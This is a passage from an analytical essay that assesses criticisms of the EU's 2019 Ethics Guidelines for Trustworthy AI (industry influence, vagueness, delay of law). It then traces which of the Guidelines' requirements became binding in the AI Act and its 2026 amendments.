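Klöver and Fanta reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", although they quoted a footnote that survived. The main text also keeps a short passage in which the group writes that AI may raise serious concerns in the more distant future, and that these are uncertain but could have a high impact and need regular assessment.

The passage lost most of its content. In the draft, the group named three possible developments: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. It warned that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers, that moral agents might make it harder to hold humans responsible, and that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully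 built those values in. The final footnote mentions such possibilities only as examples that some people take seriously and many others consider unrealistic.

Industry does not seem to have been behind this change. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to withdraw over it. Consistent with this, Smuha writes that the group argued about general intelligence and moral agents until the last hour of its last meeting, and she counts this among the disputes that often did not follow stakeholder lines. Many AI researchers in 2019 sincerely thought such scenarios were science fiction, so Floridi's funding seems weak evidence that industry was responsible.

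### Is the text empty?

Metzinger's criticism of the content was harsh. In extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, he calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and accuses the group of glossing over difficult problems such as explainability. But he did not condemn everything in them. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes a passage in which Metzinger finds the legal basis in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable. What the group had destroyed, in his view, was the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. (Haggstrom was not a neutral reader. He had helped Metzinger with passages that the group did not adopt.)

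Klöver and Fanta sympathised with Metzinger but found the Guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. Their example was assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops it. The two judgements are compatible because the Guidelines contain a lot of detail about how an organisation should examine its AI but much less about which uses it should give up. Molavi (2019), in the same law journal as Smuha's defence, likewise argued that the Guidelines needed effective red lines and had weaknesses in enforcement.

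Lack of time is a more ordinary explanation than lobbying for the missing case studies. In the draft, the group promised to adapt the assessment list to several specific uses in the final version. Smuha writes that the group planned to test the list on a few such cases before publication but ran out of time, and proposed the pilot phase instead.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

A separate objection concerns the name "Trustworthy AI". Metzinger called the idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought the idea hid a practical danger, which is that good, robust AI would make a corporation's or government's unethical behaviour more effective.

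Other critics had raised the conceptual point about the draft, and the group added a paragraph in response. Smuha quotes the group's answer that trustworthiness belongs to the whole socio-technical system, including the people and organisations that build, deploy and use the technology. By this definition, Metzinger's example of a government that tracks its opponents with facial recognition is not Trustworthy AI, however well the software works.

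The definition is harder to apply, though. A company that fills in the assessment list is judging its own product and can answer dishonestly. Customers who read "trustworthy AI" are also likely to think of the product rather than its owner. Metzinger later softened his position. In April 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, published *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background. The article repeated that there were conceptual problems with calling technology trustworthy, but called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

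Metzinger also suspected that the real purpose of the phrase "trustworthy AI" was to develop future markets. In its draft, the group had said openly that it hoped ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI" and that trust would help European companies compete.

### The opposite complaint

Not every critic thought the group had been too kind to industry. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, responded to the draft with *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, which called the hope of competing through trust "wishful thinking". The Center argued that people adopt AI because it is cheap, effective and innovative, and that there is little evidence that trust beyond a basic level makes a difference.

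The Center mainly complained that the draft was too negative about AI. It thought the group exaggerated threats to democracy without evidence and ignored cases where algorithms are less biased than people. It also wanted the group to drop transparency and explainability as requirements. It argued that humans do not have to explain every decision, and that such rules could exclude the most accurate algorithms or force companies to reveal their source code. It preferred "algorithmic accountability", under which an operator has controls to verify that a system works as intended and to correct harmful results. This approach would help the operator more than people who want to contest a decision.

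The Center also objected to the word "never" in the passage on government scoring, since schools and credit agencies have long scored people. It welcomed that the Guidelines would not be binding, but worried that a planned scheme for organisations to endorse them could become "backdoor regulation". Metzinger, by contrast, feared that voluntary ethics would prevent binding law.

The Center got some of what it asked for. The group removed the "never" and became more positive about AI in public services. But it kept transparency among the seven requirements and explicability among the four principles. Many others also commented, so the changes may have had little to do with the Center.

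### Did the exercise delay law?

Metzinger argues that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay laws that might disrupt their business. He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians also stage such debates for show, as a substitute for regulation.

One event seems to support him. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta concluded that the suspension suited Digitaleurope and its members. However, the delay was short. The draft scheduled the Policy and Investment Recommendations, which were to cover regulation, for May 2019, and they appeared on 26 June.

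Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidance and that expert groups cannot make law, so complaints about the Guidelines' status should go to the Commission. She adds that the group wrote that it did not intend to replace or discourage regulation, that existing EU law continued to apply to AI, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new rules.

The first reply clears the group of ethics-washing but doesn't explain why the Commission asked for ethics before law. The disclaimer is weak evidence, because an organisation engaged in ethics-washing would also have reason to write one. Smuha's best evidence is the June Recommendations, of which the European Commission counts 33. They include a call to explore binding regulation for the critical concerns. For systems that could significantly affect people's lives, the group also wanted policymakers to consider mandatory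 traceability, auditability and oversight before use. A group that existed to prevent legislation would be unlikely to ask for this. But Pachl, who shared responsibility for drafting the Recommendations with Bonefeld-Dahl, told EUobserver that the part on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down".

The pilot phase gives some support to the charge of ethics-washing. Bonefeld-Dahl welcomed it as a way to avoid the "unforeseen consequences of policy making", and Smuha praised the Commission for "learning rather than rushing" into regulation. Testing rules before making them compulsory is often sensible, but Smuha was still describing a choice to wait.

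By April 2020 Metzinger had a different complaint. The Commission had published a White Paper on its plans for AI that February, and he and Coeckelbergh reported that many members of the group thought it had come too soon. The Commission had not waited for the group's final results and had removed almost all of the ethics. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". This serious criticism fits badly with the idea that the Commission was using ethics to delay legislation, and better with another of Metzinger's descriptions, that ethics served as decoration for an investment strategy.

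### How the three claims stand

The claim that industry shaped the text has the best support, mainly from the red lines. It does not apply to everything Metzinger disliked, since academics led the fight over long-term risks and the transparency requirements survived. The claim that the text lacks substance is right about prohibitions but mostly wrong about procedure.

The claim about delay is the weakest of the three if it means that the group or the Commission set up the exercise to prevent legislation. Nobody has produced evidence of such a plan, and within three months of the Guidelines' publication the same group asked the EU to consider binding rules. Some business members may well have hoped that the exercise would prevent legislation, and a voluntary text gave them an argument for waiting.

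## How much of the Guidelines reached the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains binding rules that correspond to most of the Guidelines' seven requirements. These rules apply mainly to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and companies do not have to comply with most of them until December 2027 or later. The Act does not list the four principles, though traces of each are easy to find.

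### From the Guidelines to the Act

The Commission adopted a Communication (a policy paper) on the day the Guidelines came out. According to Smuha, the Commission used it to welcome the group's work and support its ethical framework. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. In April 2021 it proposed a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

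The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators reached an informal deal in December 2023, and both institutions approved it in the spring of 2024.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires openness about certain others, and leaves most of the rest alone. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most duties fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and some on deployers, who use it.

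### Seven principles in the preamble

Several of the Act's recitals mention the Guidelines by name. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7* page, the rules for high-risk systems should "take into account" the Guidelines.

The main passage, on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 27* page, credits the group with "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are the seven requirements renamed, from human agency and oversight to accountability. The recital does not list the original four principles, although it mentions personal autonomy, unintended harm, fairness and explainability. The group had justified each requirement by a principle and each principle by fundamental rights, but Recital 27 leaves out the middle step.

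Courts can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital is not itself binding and cannot override the articles. A judge deciding whether a hiring system was "sufficiently transparent" under Article 13 could consult Recital 27. But no authority could fine a company just for ignoring the recital's aim that AI should benefit all human beings.

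In the Act's articles, the Guidelines appear in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate these codes, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 95* page shows, but companies are not legally required to sign them. A code can extend the high-risk requirements to other systems, or cover elements of the Guidelines with clear objectives and ways to measure progress. Recital 165 also encourages providers and deployers to apply elements of the Guidelines voluntarily.

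### The general principles Parliament wanted

Parliament tried to give the principles more force. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the proposal by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment added Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems", which is available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, which were the Guidelines' seven requirements without accountability.

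A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the amendments as centred on universal ethical principles and human rights. This overstates the effect of Article 4a. Under its second paragraph, providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the high-risk requirements. For other systems, the principles would have applied through existing provisions, standards and codes, "without creating new obligations". The maker of a low-risk app would have had to try to follow the principles, with little indication of how. The third paragraph was stronger because it would have required standards bodies to treat the principles as objectives when writing technical standards for high-risk AI.

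The final Act has no such article, but Recital 27 defines the six principles in almost the same words. It also names a seventh, accountability, without defining it, probably because negotiators added only the name to Parliament's six definitions. They also weakened the instruction to standards bodies, which are only encouraged to consider the principles.

### What became binding

The table pairs each requirement with the closest binding duties. Most of the articles are in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The pairing is an interpretation, since the Act does not match its articles to the Guidelines.

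| Requirement | Closest binding duties (article) | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (14), fundamental rights impact assessment (27) | High-risk; only some deployers for 27 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | High-risk |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training and test data (10) | High-risk; data protection law applies separately |
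| Transparency | Record-keeping (12), information for deployers (13), disclosure (50), explanation of decisions (86) | High-risk, except 50 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (10), accessibility (16) | High-risk |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little | Mostly voluntary codes (95) |
| Accountability | Record-keeping (12), quality management with assigned responsibilities (17), explanation of decisions (86) | High-risk |

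Human oversight is one of the closest matches between the Guidelines and the Act. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The expert group had included a question about a stop button in its 2019 assessment list. Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would help an employee who approves 400 recommendations an hour, though neither article sets a maximum pace.

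Other articles match the Guidelines less closely. Article 10 is mainly about whether data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, so it does more for data quality than for privacy. Article 13 requires information for deployers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, must get instructions explaining its accuracy and limits, but the article does not require anyone to inform the patient.

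People affected by a decision have to rely on Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right could therefore apply to a rejected loan application but not to a song recommendation.

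This right is narrower than the principle of explicability, which also covers people affected indirectly. It is firmer in one respect, because the article has no "as far as possible" exception for black-box systems. But a bank might comply by explaining its decision without explaining how the model works internally. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains an equivalent one.

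Article 27 requires an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before its first use. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The group had wanted such an assessment before development, when the design is easier to change.

The main duty that reaches beyond high-risk systems is disclosure under Article 50. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Generative systems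 already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

Environmental well-being and stakeholder participation stayed mostly voluntary, and both are suggested topics for codes of conduct under Article 95. The Commission must ask standards bodies to work on reducing the energy that high-risk systems consume, but SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of AI companies' own obligations "meager". Beneficence, which the group had moved from the principles to the requirements, appears mainly in a recital and in the voluntary codes.

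### The 2026 postponement

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

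In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), the legislators explain the postponement by saying that technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The postponement includes the fundamental rights impact assessment. It does not mention the right to an explanation, but people may find that right hard to use before December 2027 because it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which is also postponed.

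The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which applies to all providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators cited the burden on smaller companies. Human oversight depends on people who understand the system, so the Act now does less to support the group's first requirement, although it still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

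### Red lines after all

Article 5 of the Act lists forbidden uses of AI, whereas the group had removed such a list from its Guidelines. The table compares Article 5 with the concerns of 2019.

| Concern | Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context |
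| Automatic identification | Existing law must clearly justify it | Live biometric identification by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Duty to disclose, unless obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Serious concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |
| Manipulation | AI should not unjustifiably manipulate people | Banned if it seriously distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
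| Predictive policing | Example of a conflict between principles | Banned if it predicts a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits |

The Act's ban on scoring is closer to the final Guidelines than to the draft, which said "never", because it depends on how the score affects people. But it covers companies as well as governments. The exceptions to the ban on live identification include searches for missing people and suspects of serious crimes, and imminent threats to life. Police normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. They could look for one kidnapper in a crowded square, for example, but they could not identify everyone there.

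The Act has a test for manipulation, which the Guidelines lacked. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An app that nags its user to take a medicine is clearly allowed. A shopping assistant that gives false stock levels to sell a €5 phone case probably falls outside this ban too, because the harm is small, though consumer law may still forbid the deception.

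The ban on predictive policing largely does not cover the group's example. Parliament had wanted to ban systems based on location or past criminal behaviour as well, but the final version applies only to predictions about individuals. Police may still use AI to forecast which districts will have more burglaries, so the conflict between safety and privacy remains.

Legislators also banned practices that were not among the critical concerns of 2019, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. The Omnibus added bans on AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These added bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover providers whose systems are meant to produce such material, and providers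 whose systems lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it. In the preamble, legislators justify the new bans partly by citing the victims' rights to dignity, autonomy and integrity, which the group had linked to its first two principles.

Article 5 of the AI Act weakens the claim that the Guidelines served to delay law. Of the four red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed, two are now partial bans, one is a disclosure duty, and one lies outside the Act. The industry members who had the term "red lines" removed in 2019 gained at most some time.

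It is hard to tell how much the Guidelines delayed binding law. Two years passed between the Guidelines and the Commission's proposal, and nearly four more before the first bans applied in February 2025. Without the Guidelines, the Commission might have proposed a law sooner, but it might also have had less to propose. The clearest delay was unrelated to voluntary ethics and came in 2026, when legislators postponed their own rules, citing missing standards and authorities.

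### A conflict that the law settles

The Omnibus added an Article 4a to the Act to address a conflict between fairness and privacy. This article is unrelated to the Article 4a that Parliament proposed in 2023. A company that wants to check whether its hiring system rejects applicants from an ethnic minority more often than others may need data on ethnicity. EU law protects such data as a special category of personal data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation.

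Article 4a allows the company to process such data "exceptionally", where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The company must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control who can use them, and exclude other parties from access. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

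The permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. Legislators extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, because bias can arise there too. Their example was a tool that scores applications for public permits. For these newly covered cases, the article allows checks for bias under strict conditions but does not require them.

This is more definite than the Guidelines, which leave the organisation to weigh privacy against fairness. Privacy can be limited for the sake of fairness when no less intrusive method works, and only as far as necessary. Lawyers can still argue about what is "strictly necessary", and the ban on other parties accessing the data could make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

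The Act covers few conflicts in such detail. For high-risk systems in general, Article 9 requires "an appropriate balance" between measures and requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It has no formula for weighing accuracy against explanations.

### Influence or shared vocabulary?

Recitals 7, 27 and 165 and Article 95 show directly that legislators used the Guidelines. For most of the Act, the evidence of their influence is resemblance and timing. The White Paper's topics all fall within the group's requirements and reappear in Articles 10 and 12 to 15. In June 2019, the group had also recommended that policymakers consider mandatory traceability and oversight. Influence is likely here, but these topics were already common in AI ethics. AI4People had found that earlier statements of AI ethics largely agreed with each other, so the Commission might have arrived at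 a similar list without an expert group.

Other bodies have also been credited with shaping the Act. In the fifth recital of its 2021 proposal, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the Commission wrote that the law would protect ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and cited a resolution of October 2020. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says it successfully called for Article 86. BEUC also had a seat in the expert group that wrote the Guidelines, so its call was not clearly independent of them.

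Many lawyers see the Act as product-safety law more than applied ethics, and its text gives them good reason to. A provider of high-risk AI has to test the system, document it and attach the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Importers and distributors must check for the mark. The stop button, too, is an ordinary feature of industrial machinery. The Omnibus strengthens the link to product-safety law by letting the Commission limit the Act's high-risk duties for products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well.

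Product safety does not account for the Act's right to an explanation of a decision or its ban on social scoring, though, because ordinary product safety rules cover neither. These provisions protect fundamental rights, which were also the group's starting point. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, Smuha, the group's former coordinator, contrasts the EU with regulators elsewhere that mostly issued ethics guidelines, and writes that the EU "opted for binding rules instead". "Instead" slightly oversimplifies the history, since the EU had tried guidelines first.

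Most plausibly, the Guidelines helped decide what the Act would cover, while product law supplied most of the means of enforcing it. This would also explain why so little of the requirement for societal and environmental well-being reached the Act. A provider can test a hiring system for accuracy before selling it, but certifying that the system will be good for society is much harder.
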